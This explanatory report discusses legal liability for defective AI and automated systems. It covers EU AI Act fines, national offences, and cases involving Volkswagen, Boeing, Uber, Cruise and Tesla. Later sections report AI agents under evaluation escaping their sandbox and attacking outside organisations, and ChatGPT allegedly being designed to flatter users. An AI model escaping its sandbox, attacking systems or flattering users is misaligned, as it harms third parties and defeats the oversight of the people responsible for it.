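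The lower maximum can make a fine a weak deterrent for small firms. Suppose the small company skips a €200,000 study of older patients. Even if every fine were the full €600,000, the company would save money on average if its chance of being caught were below one in three. It would still have to consider compensation, which the Act doesn't reduce for small firms.

Article 99 of the Act requires an authority to consider all relevant circumstances when deciding whether to fine a company and how much. One listed factor is "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement". Others include the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, the company's size, any money it gained, the safeguards it had in place, how far it cooperated, and whether it reported the breach itself. The Act gives no weights or formula for combining these factors.

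Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital could be fined in one country and exempt in another. The maximum fine for the EU's own institutions is €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches.

The penalty rules have applied since August 2025, but nobody can be fined for breaking the high-risk requirements until those start to apply, in December 2027 or August 2028.

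### Does a fine require fault?

Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider "intentionally or negligently" broke the rules, withheld or misstated information, ignored a requested measure or refused access for an evaluation. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

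Article 101 allows a fine only if the developer was at least negligent, while Article 99 lists fault as just one of the factors to consider. Under Article 101, a model developer that misleads the Commission faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main rules. Under Article 99, a triage provider faces a lower maximum for misleading a national authority than for breaking the main rules.

It isn't settled whether an authority could fine a company under Article 99 for an honest error. The closest precedent is a data protection case, *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2023. Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord, had kept tenants' personal data in an archive without checking whether it still needed the data. Berlin's data protection authority fined it about €14.4 million in 2019. A Berlin court closed the case because it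 read German law as requiring the authority to trace the breach to a particular manager.

The EU court ruled that an authority can fine a company without first attributing the breach to an identified person, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. Heuking's *ECJ on Deutsche Wohnen SE case* (2023), a law firm's summary, explains that the authority doesn't have to prove that any member of the management was at fault or knew of the breach. Pingen's *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines* (2024) adds that the person who committed the breach can be anyone acting on the company's behalf.

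The minimum level of fault is fairly low. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it realised this. The company whose tester, salesman and manager each knew one part of the problem would therefore struggle to avoid a fine by showing that none of them knew all of it.

The argument for applying the same rule to Article 99 is that it and the data protection regulation use the same words to list the intentional or negligent character of a breach as a factor. The EU court relied partly on the regulation's list when it concluded that fault was required. EU legislators adopted the AI Act six months after the judgment, so they had reason to expect courts to read the phrase the same way.

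There are also good arguments against requiring fault for fines under Article 99. The legislators made fault an express condition in Article 101 and could have done the same in Article 99. They also left more of the penalty rules to member states, whereas the court stressed that the conditions for data protection fines must be uniform. And EU law doesn't always require fault for a penalty. In *Hansen* (1990), the same court let Denmark punish an employer for its driver's breaches of the rules on driving hours without proof that the employer was at fault.

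The first argument is probably stronger because the wording is similar, but no EU court has decided the point. The question matters most for a provider like the one whose contractor supplied 200 records with the wrong pulse. That provider may have to compensate patients even if it took reasonable care. If *Deutsche Wohnen* applies, an authority can't also fine it; otherwise, the authority can fine it but doesn't have to.

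Another open question is whether the maximum fine under the AI Act depends on the turnover of the company alone or of its whole group. According to the court's press release, *Only a wrongful infringement of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2023), a data protection fine on one company in a group depends on the whole group's turnover. If the AI Act works the same way, a subsidiary with €20 million in sales could face a maximum fine based on billions in group turnover.

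### The same missing test, forgotten or hidden

Suppose the triage provider has a turnover of €800 million and sells the tool in 2029, when the requirements apply. It never ran an adequate test on patients aged 80 or over. The maximum fine is €24 million, whatever the provider's reason for not running one.

In one version, the developers forgot about age. In the other, the head of product removed the test from the plan because he expected a bad result. When the authority later asked for the plan, he sent a version that had never included the test.

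| Factor | Forgotten | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Negligent | Intentional |
| How the authority found out | The provider reported it | A hospital complained |
| Cooperation | Handed over every file | Sent an altered plan |
| Safeguards in the company | A review procedure that didn't mention age | A procedure that he overrode |
| Money gained | €200,000, the cost of the study | €200,000, plus three months of early sales |
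| Help for patients | Hospitals warned the same day | No warning until the authority ordered it |
| Patients affected | The same | The same |

If the test was forgotten, most of the factors point to a fine far below €24 million. The authority might issue only a warning if nobody was hurt. A death would raise the fine in both versions, because the damage counts whether or not anyone intended it.

If the test was hidden, nearly every factor supports a fine towards the top of the range. The provider also committed a separate breach, with a maximum fine of €8 million, by sending the altered plan in reply to a request. Article 99 doesn't set out how to combine fines for linked breaches, so national law would determine whether the total could reach €32 million.

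If the authority had never asked for the plan, the rule on misleading replies wouldn't apply. But the head of product would still have let the company issue a declaration of conformity that he had reason to think was false, and making this declaration is one of a provider's main duties.

A company that discovers it forgot to run a test has a strong reason to report the omission quickly. Reporting it helps the company on several of the factors used to set the fine, and makes it harder for anyone to argue later that the omission was deliberate.

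### Italy's planned offences

Fines under Article 99 apply to companies and other operators, and the manager who made the decision may never pay anything, but that manager can be held personally liable under criminal law.

Italy plans to criminalise some failures to take AI safety measures. Its AI law, Law 132 of 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025), took effect on 10 October 2025. Under Article 24, the government must create one or more offences for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI. The offences are to cover intentional and negligent failures, but only those that create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security.

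Such an offence would not require anyone to die. If the triage tool put an elderly man with pneumonia at the bottom of the list and a nurse rescued him, a prosecutor could still argue that the man had been in concrete danger.

On 24 June 2026, the Italian government sent the Senate a draft decree, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), which would add an Article 437-bis to the criminal code. The article would cover anyone involved in designing, training, producing, selling or professionally using a high-risk AI system who fails to adopt suitable technical safety measures. It also deals with missing human oversight.

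A missing test may not count as a missing safety measure, because a test finds a weakness, whereas an alert or a nurse's recheck protects the patient from it. A prosecutor might therefore do better to focus on the missing recheck and use the missing test to explain why nobody arranged one.

The draft would also let prosecutors pursue companies under a 2001 law that makes them liable for certain crimes committed in their interest. A company can generally defend itself under that law by showing that it had adopted and followed a suitable system for preventing such crimes. A provider's quality system could be useful evidence if its staff used it.

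According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the Italian government had twelve months to use its mandate, which would put the deadline in October 2026. The offences were still a draft in September, and it is unclear whether the government has adopted them since. Unless it has, Italian prosecutors have to rely on existing crimes such as negligent homicide, which requires a death.

### Canada's lapsed bill

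Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have treated careless and reckless release of AI systems differently. It was part of a bill introduced in June 2022, which lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

The bill would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. A company that broke those rules could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was higher. It would have had a defence if it proved that it had taken due care to prevent the breach.

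A more serious offence would have applied to anyone who made an AI system available knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm then occurred. A company could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5% of its revenue, and an individual could have gone to prison for almost five years.

The bill didn't specify whether "likely" referred to the risk to a particular person or the risk that anyone at all would be harmed, so courts would have had to decide. With a 2% miss rate, the triage tool is unlikely to harm any particular emergency patient, but it is almost certain to harm somebody once 20 hospitals use it.

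### Lying to a regulator

Prosecutors don't need a special AI offence to charge someone who lies about a test. They also don't have to prove that the lie caused a death, which is often the hardest part of a homicide case.

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, or to conceal a material fact from it by a trick or scheme. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. A manufacturer seeking 510(k) clearance must state that it believes its data are truthful and accurate and that it has omitted no material fact. If the head of product deleted the failed result for older patients and then signed that statement, the original test report would be the main evidence against him.

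If the engineer who signed the failed report without reading it had told the FDA that every test had passed, his statement would have been false, but he wouldn't have known it. Carelessness isn't enough for this offence, so a prosecutor would have to prove wilful blindness.

Falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. So a manager who changes a threshold after a patient has died, to mislead investigators, can face a much longer sentence than for deciding to release the tool.

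Deceiving a customer can be fraud. Under German law, the prosecutor must show that the deception caused a financial loss and that the offender wanted an unlawful gain. A hospital that paid for a tool for patients of all ages but received one that was unsafe for its oldest patients has arguably suffered such a loss, even if no patient was harmed.

A company may face both a fine and a prosecution for the same conduct. In its July 2026 amendment, the European Union reminded member states of the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence. The reminder concerns new bans on AI systems that produce sexual images without consent, but the rule comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and isn't limited to those bans.

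### The US Senate proposals

Existing criminal law is better suited to people who lie than to an AI agent that breaks into a computer without being told to. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. The hearing followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

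Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

Accounts of the required fault differ. Before the announcement, Roll Call described liability for "reckless design" by developers and "reckless deployment" by users. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so on this account a developer could commit a crime without being aware of any risk.

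Hawley's summary at the hearing was even stricter: "If you break it, you pay for it", according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Taken literally, that is strict liability, which Ohm also recommended for developers. Strict liability is reasonable for compensation but harsh for prison sentences, and Murphy wants executives to face possible jail time.

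Test records would be central under the version 葉 describes. Leading developers already measure how well their models can hack, so most could hardly deny knowing about the ability. The argument would be about whether their safeguards were reasonable. Skipping the measurement wouldn't help a developer much, because a jury could decide that the developer should have known.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China, and the White House preferred a set of safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding".

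Another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act, has made more progress. It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

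### How certain the court must be

The same evidence can be enough for compensation and too weak for a conviction, because the standard of proof differs.

| Proceeding | Usual standard |
|---|---|
| US civil claim | More likely than not |
| US agency penalty | Usually more likely than not |
| European Commission fine | Precise and consistent evidence, with any doubt benefiting the company |
| German civil claim | The judge is convinced, with a degree of certainty that silences reasonable doubts |
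| German administrative fine, if the company contests it in court | Broadly as in a criminal trial |
| Criminal trial | Beyond reasonable doubt, or an equivalent |

Courts will probably apply a standard of proof to the Commission's AI fines similar to the one they use in competition cases. For national fines, the AI Act requires due process and an effective judicial remedy but doesn't set a standard of proof, so two countries could reach different results on the same evidence.

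Suppose the access log shows that the head of product's account opened the failed test report for eight seconds the evening before release. A colleague remembers him complaining that week about "the numbers for the over-80s" but isn't sure which day. The head of product says he clicked on the wrong file and was complaining about sales.

A US civil jury could easily find it more likely than not that he knew about the failure. In a criminal trial, eight seconds and an uncertain memory would probably leave a reasonable doubt. If he had forwarded the report with the comment "not before launch", that doubt would be much harder to maintain.

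Missing evidence also has different effects in civil and criminal cases. If a provider withholds its test results in a civil claim under the EU's product liability directive, the court can presume that the tool was defective. A criminal court can't convict a manager just because the company's file is incomplete, since the prosecution has to prove what he knew. If he is acquitted, the family can usually still seek compensation from the company, because a reasonable doubt about his knowledge doesn't show that the tool was safe.

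## Cases in which test records decided the degree of fault

Investigators in real cases have sometimes had much better evidence than an eight-second entry in an access log. The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply yet, so no court has judged a company's compliance with them. The closest decided cases concern cars and aircraft, whose makers also do much of their own testing.

| Case | What the company tested | What staff hid or disregarded | Outcome for the company | Still undecided |
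|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Exhaust emissions | Hid software that recognised the test | Guilty plea, $2.8 billion criminal fine | What its chief executive knew |
| Boeing | A flight-control system | Withheld a change from the regulator | Fraud charge, dropped in return for payments | Whether anyone was criminally to blame for the deaths |
| Uber | A self-driving car | Did little about test drivers who stopped watching the road | No charge | Whether the company was negligent |
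| Cruise | A driverless taxi | Left the worst part of a crash out of reports | Small fines and a suspended permit | Whether the software error was negligent |
| Tesla | A driver-assistance system | Disregarded a danger to life, in the jury's view | $243 million, under appeal | Which facts persuaded the jury |

### Volkswagen's emissions software

US regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that detected these tests from the steering, speed, air pressure and running time. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

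Volkswagen's official test records were accurate, but they didn't show how much its diesel cars polluted on the road. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements made with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled about 500,000 cars for an update that didn't solve the problem. In September 2015, it admitted that it had installed software that detected official tests and fully turned on the emissions controls only during them.

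The statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted as part of its guilty plea is the best account of who knew about the cheating. In 2006, its engineers realised that they couldn't meet the new US emissions limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they designed software to cheat the emissions tests. Some employees objected, but a senior manager decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

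In 2012, exhaust parts began to fail in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving these cars in test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the parts, so they made the software better at recognising a test. In 2015, as an investigation approached, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted documents.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. US courts sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, who had dealt with the regulators for the company, to seven years. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and gave two of them unsuspended prison sentences. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, began in September 2024 but stopped because of his health.

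Rupert Stadler, who ran Audi, told a Munich court in 2023 that he had recognised that engines might be rigged, had accepted this and had let sales continue. This amounted to conditional intent, even though he didn't write the software and hadn't confirmed what it did. He received a suspended sentence of 21 months and had to pay €1.1 million.

German compensation cases show the effect of fault even more clearly. In May 2020 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that Volkswagen had intentionally harmed a buyer by deceiving the approval authority. The buyer could return his car and get back about €25,600 of the €31,490 he had paid, after a deduction for his use of it.

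Other manufacturers had used "thermal windows", which turn down emissions controls outside a certain temperature range. These work the same way in a test and on the road if the temperature is the same, so the BGH didn't accept them alone as proof of intentional harm. After a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the BGH decided that buyers could still claim damages for a manufacturer's negligence, but only 5% to 15% of the purchase price. In August 2025 the EU court added that a manufacturer can't escape this liability just because the national authority had approved the device.

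### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. Boeing originally meant it to operate only at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds, including those shortly after take-off. The group within the Federal Aviation Administration that decides what pilots must learn didn't hear about the extension. It left MCAS out of its report on training, and pilots' manuals in the US didn't explain it.

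Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS.

A simulator session in 2012 looks especially damaging. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session but hadn't told the agency.

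In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, saw the plane's MCAS flight-control software operate at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". By his own account at the time, his earlier statements to the FAA had been an honest error. Prosecutors alleged that his crime was leaving the FAA with the wrong information after he learned it was wrong.

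Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two employees had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to have its prosecution deferred. But in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted Forkner, one of the two, of fraud. The other was never charged. Forkner's lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. Boeing's admission didn't establish his intent, which the jury needed to find beyond reasonable doubt to convict him.

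The case against the company then took another four years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, an official chronology, these were the main steps:

- In October 2022 the trial court held that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed families of people who died.
- In May 2024 the Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper programme for preventing fraud.
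- Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but the court rejected the terms that December.
- In May 2025 the two sides signed a new agreement under which the Department wouldn't prosecute.
- The court dismissed the charge in November 2025.

Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing had agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. Some families challenged the dismissal of the criminal case as contrary to the public interest. Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reported that the Fifth Circuit ruled in March 2026 that it had no power to review that question, and in May refused to rehear the case.

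The civil trials over the Ethiopian crash don't require juries to decide whether Boeing was careless or reckless in ignoring a ten-second reaction. Boeing accepted liability for compensation in 2021, and the families agreed not to seek punitive damages. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* described the third trial as the most evidence-packed yet, but that trial is about how much Boeing must pay.

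### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. The designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms.

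Uber relied on the driver to catch such errors. Vasquez had looked at her phone throughout the trip, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little to counter people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager. It filmed its drivers but seldom checked the footage, and months before the crash it had cut each car's crew from two people to one.

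Robbie Miller, a manager in the programme, had also emailed a warning to executives five days before the crash. He wrote that the cars were routinely in accidents, usually because of the driver or the technology, and criticised the company's response. The news site The Information later published the email.

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor handling the case, concluded that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She gave no detailed reasons, so it isn't clear whether the problem was the evidence, the law on corporate crime or the driver's role. Uber had already settled with members of Herzberg's family, and no civil jury considered the company's conduct.

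Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Endangerment is a less serious offence because it doesn't require a death, but in Arizona it requires recklessness, so she admitted a higher degree of fault than she was originally charged with.

The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, but a careful company would still find it hard to ignore its findings. A triage provider that relies on nurses to catch errors, but never checks whether they still catch them at 3 a.m., has the same weakness as Uber's programme.

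### Cruise's crash reports

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had video of all this within hours. The crash report it filed the next day with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, left out the dragging. In meetings with regulators, Cruise staff tried to show the full video, but poor internet connections interrupted some of the showings. The staff didn't describe what happened after the first impact.

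Lawyers hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence they had seen didn't establish an intention to mislead. But ten months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had committed a crime by filing a false report to influence an investigation.

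California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars within weeks of the crash. The company later agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to a California regulator. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

None of these proceedings decided whether Cruise should have foreseen the software's mistake, though the dispute would have been about that question if Cruise had reported the dragging on the first day. A person trapped under a car after a collision with another vehicle is an unusual case, and missing it in testing might well have been an honest error.

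### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had overridden the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot should not have worked on that road. They pointed out that the NTSB had recommended in 2017, after an earlier death, that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. They also used Elon Musk's public statements to argue that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much.

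Tesla had said for years that it didn't have certain recordings from the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered them from the car's computer and concluded that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes. Tesla said it had made mistakes but hadn't hidden anything on purpose.

In August 2025 the Miami jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Tesla's total as about $243 million.

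The jury found McGee twice as much to blame for the crash as Tesla, and more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages. Juries don't give reasons, and this one may have been most impressed by the unheeded recommendation, the advertising or the missing data. The main complaint was about where Tesla let people use the software and what the company told them, so the verdict doesn't mean that the software malfunctioned.

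The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that very large awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court failed to apply a Florida limit.

If that limit is based on Tesla's $43 million share, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million. If it is based on the full $129 million, the award is well below the limit. Under Florida law, the limit also depends on fault. The multiple rises to four if the defendant acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and its decision-makers knew of the danger, and there is no limit if the defendant specifically intended to harm the claimant.

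### California's suit against OpenAI

The claims against AI developers are much newer, and no court has tested the evidence. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which AI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

In this case the test itself did the damage, unlike the earlier cases, in which someone ignored or hid a test result. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that the test environment was flawed and that nobody was watching properly. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

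Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is the language of negligence. Elsewhere in the complaint he goes further, alleging that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The degree of fault depends on whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. If engineers saw an alert and carried on, that could be recklessness. If the alert sat unread among thousands of others, the company was at most negligent, like the fictional engineer who signed a failed report without opening it.

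Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI could have concealed incidents, or the gap could have an innocent explanation, for example if OpenAI discovered many of them late or used a narrower definition in public. A court would need the date and severity of each incident to tell which, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to hand over such details.

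OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the company's response "extensive and transparent" and mentioned detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards.

The case may end without a finding on the degree of fault. California's Unfair Competition Law generally doesn't require proof that a company meant to mislead anyone, and Bonta's other claim, public nuisance, depends mainly on whether OpenAI's conduct unreasonably endangers the public. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations.

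He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They would be far higher if the court counted each person misled by a safety claim as a separate violation.

Unlike Cruise, OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken a reporting duty. California's frontier-model law didn't require it to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That makes silence harder to treat as wrongdoing and helps explain why the complaint focuses on what OpenAI said about its safety practices.

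### The states' suits over ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more. They say ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also accuse the company of failing to disclose known risks adequately.

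OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) includes the fuller statement.

Test records could decide only the allegation about known risks. If OpenAI measured before a release how often ChatGPT agreed with deluded users, the results would show what the company knew, and the release notes would show what it told the public. As with the triage tool, the harm alone is weak evidence of fault.

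Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June on counts that cover nearly the whole range of fault. The ten counts include strict liability, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026). The attorney general also wants OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to pay personally for what the complaint calls his "reckless and willful conduct".

Lawyers normally plead several degrees of fault at once because they file before they have seen the defendant's documents, so their allegations call for caution. That applies to a private suit by Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into a mental health crisis. His *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". Evidence of whether anyone shortened the tests, and why, would have to come from OpenAI's plans and emails.

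### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in the summer of 2026. The OpenAI case concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The Commission's AI Office sent the requests because it thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

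As of 6 December, the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, but people familiar with the matter expected proceedings in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company immediately responded to questions from Bloomberg, which broke the story.

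The AI Act may not apply. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". The companies can argue that the exclusion takes precedence. The Commission can reply that the word "development" would have little purpose if risks during development never counted.

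If the Commission gets past that obstacle, it must still show that the breach was at least negligent before it can impose a fine. The obvious evidence would be the risk assessments that the companies wrote before the tests. An assessment that discussed escape but relied on a barrier nobody had tried to break would suggest carelessness. If an assessment reported that a barrier had failed and the company ran the same test a week later, that would suggest more serious fault than carelessness.

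### How well the cases support a pattern

In most of the decided cases, the authorities punished concealment more heavily than the technical error. The German diesel cases are the best evidence, because the same courts applied the same law to similar technology. Buyers got most of the price back if the software recognised a test, but usually at most 15% of it if the software turned down the emission controls without recognising a test.

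In the Boeing and Cruise cases, the criminal charge concerned what the company had told its regulator, not its engineering. That may be partly because lies are easier to prove than carelessness. A prosecutor needed only Cruise's report and the video to show that the report was false. Proving that Boeing's four-second assumption was reckless would have required experts on how pilots react, and Boeing would have brought its own. The choice of charges may therefore reflect which cases prosecutors can win as well as which conduct is worse.

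Disregarding known problems did not always count heavily in deciding fault. Uber's managers had footage of their drivers and a written warning, but only the driver was convicted.

Boeing is also an awkward example because it admitted deceiving the FAA about an aircraft whose crashes later killed 346 people, yet no court convicted the company or any employee. Nor do fines closely match how much a company concealed. Volkswagen paid 5,600 times as much in its criminal case as Cruise did, though Volkswagen had also deceived regulators for years and made money from selling the cars.

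*Benavides* fits only if disregard counts as much as concealment. Tesla's punitive damages are 400 times Cruise's criminal fine, and the jury didn't have to find that Tesla had lied to anyone. An appeals court might reduce or overturn the award.

These five cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they aren't typical, because companies settle many of the strongest claims against them. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over the 2023 death of a driver whose car hit a fire engine with Autopilot on. The terms are confidential, and IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes late settlements as Tesla's usual approach to fatal cases. Tesla has also won at trial. In 2023 a California jury cleared it over the death of another driver, Micah Lee, but that verdict attracted far less attention than the one in Miami.

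Honest errors are probably the most under-represented among these cases. If a company tested carefully, reported a failure at once and paid the victims, prosecutors have little reason to investigate and nobody publishes the file. Cases of successful concealment are missing too. Volkswagen's software let its cars pass official tests for years, and regulators began to investigate only after a nonprofit paid for road tests.

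## Whether keeping test records discourages testing

Most of the companies in those cases suffered because of emails, recordings or test results that their own staff or machines had produced. An executive could draw the wrong lesson from this and decide to test less. The reasoning would go like this:

1. A test can reveal a defect.
2. A company that knows about a defect is more at fault if it releases the product anyway.
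3. Injured people and regulators can obtain the records.
4. So a company may be better off not testing.

The first three steps are largely true. Releasing a tool after a failed test can be reckless, not just negligent. US claimants can demand internal documents before trial, and the EU's new product liability rules let courts order disclosure.

The fourth step doesn't necessarily follow. If the tool passes, the test is the company's best evidence of care. If it fails, the company can fix it before anyone is hurt. Skipping a test can also be negligent, or wilful blindness if the company already suspects the tool would fail. Whether a company is better off not testing depends on how much it stands to gain or lose from each outcome.

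### What a company saves by not testing

The Hand calculation for the €200,000 study of patients aged 80 or over used a one-in-four chance of a defect that would cause €1.66 million of harm in the first year. This example keeps those figures and assumes that fixing the tool costs €300,000.

Suppose also that families have to prove fault. Without a study they can rarely show that the tool is weak for older patients, so on average they recover only 10% of the harm. With a failed study as evidence, they recover 80%. If testing is voluntary, the provider's expected costs are:

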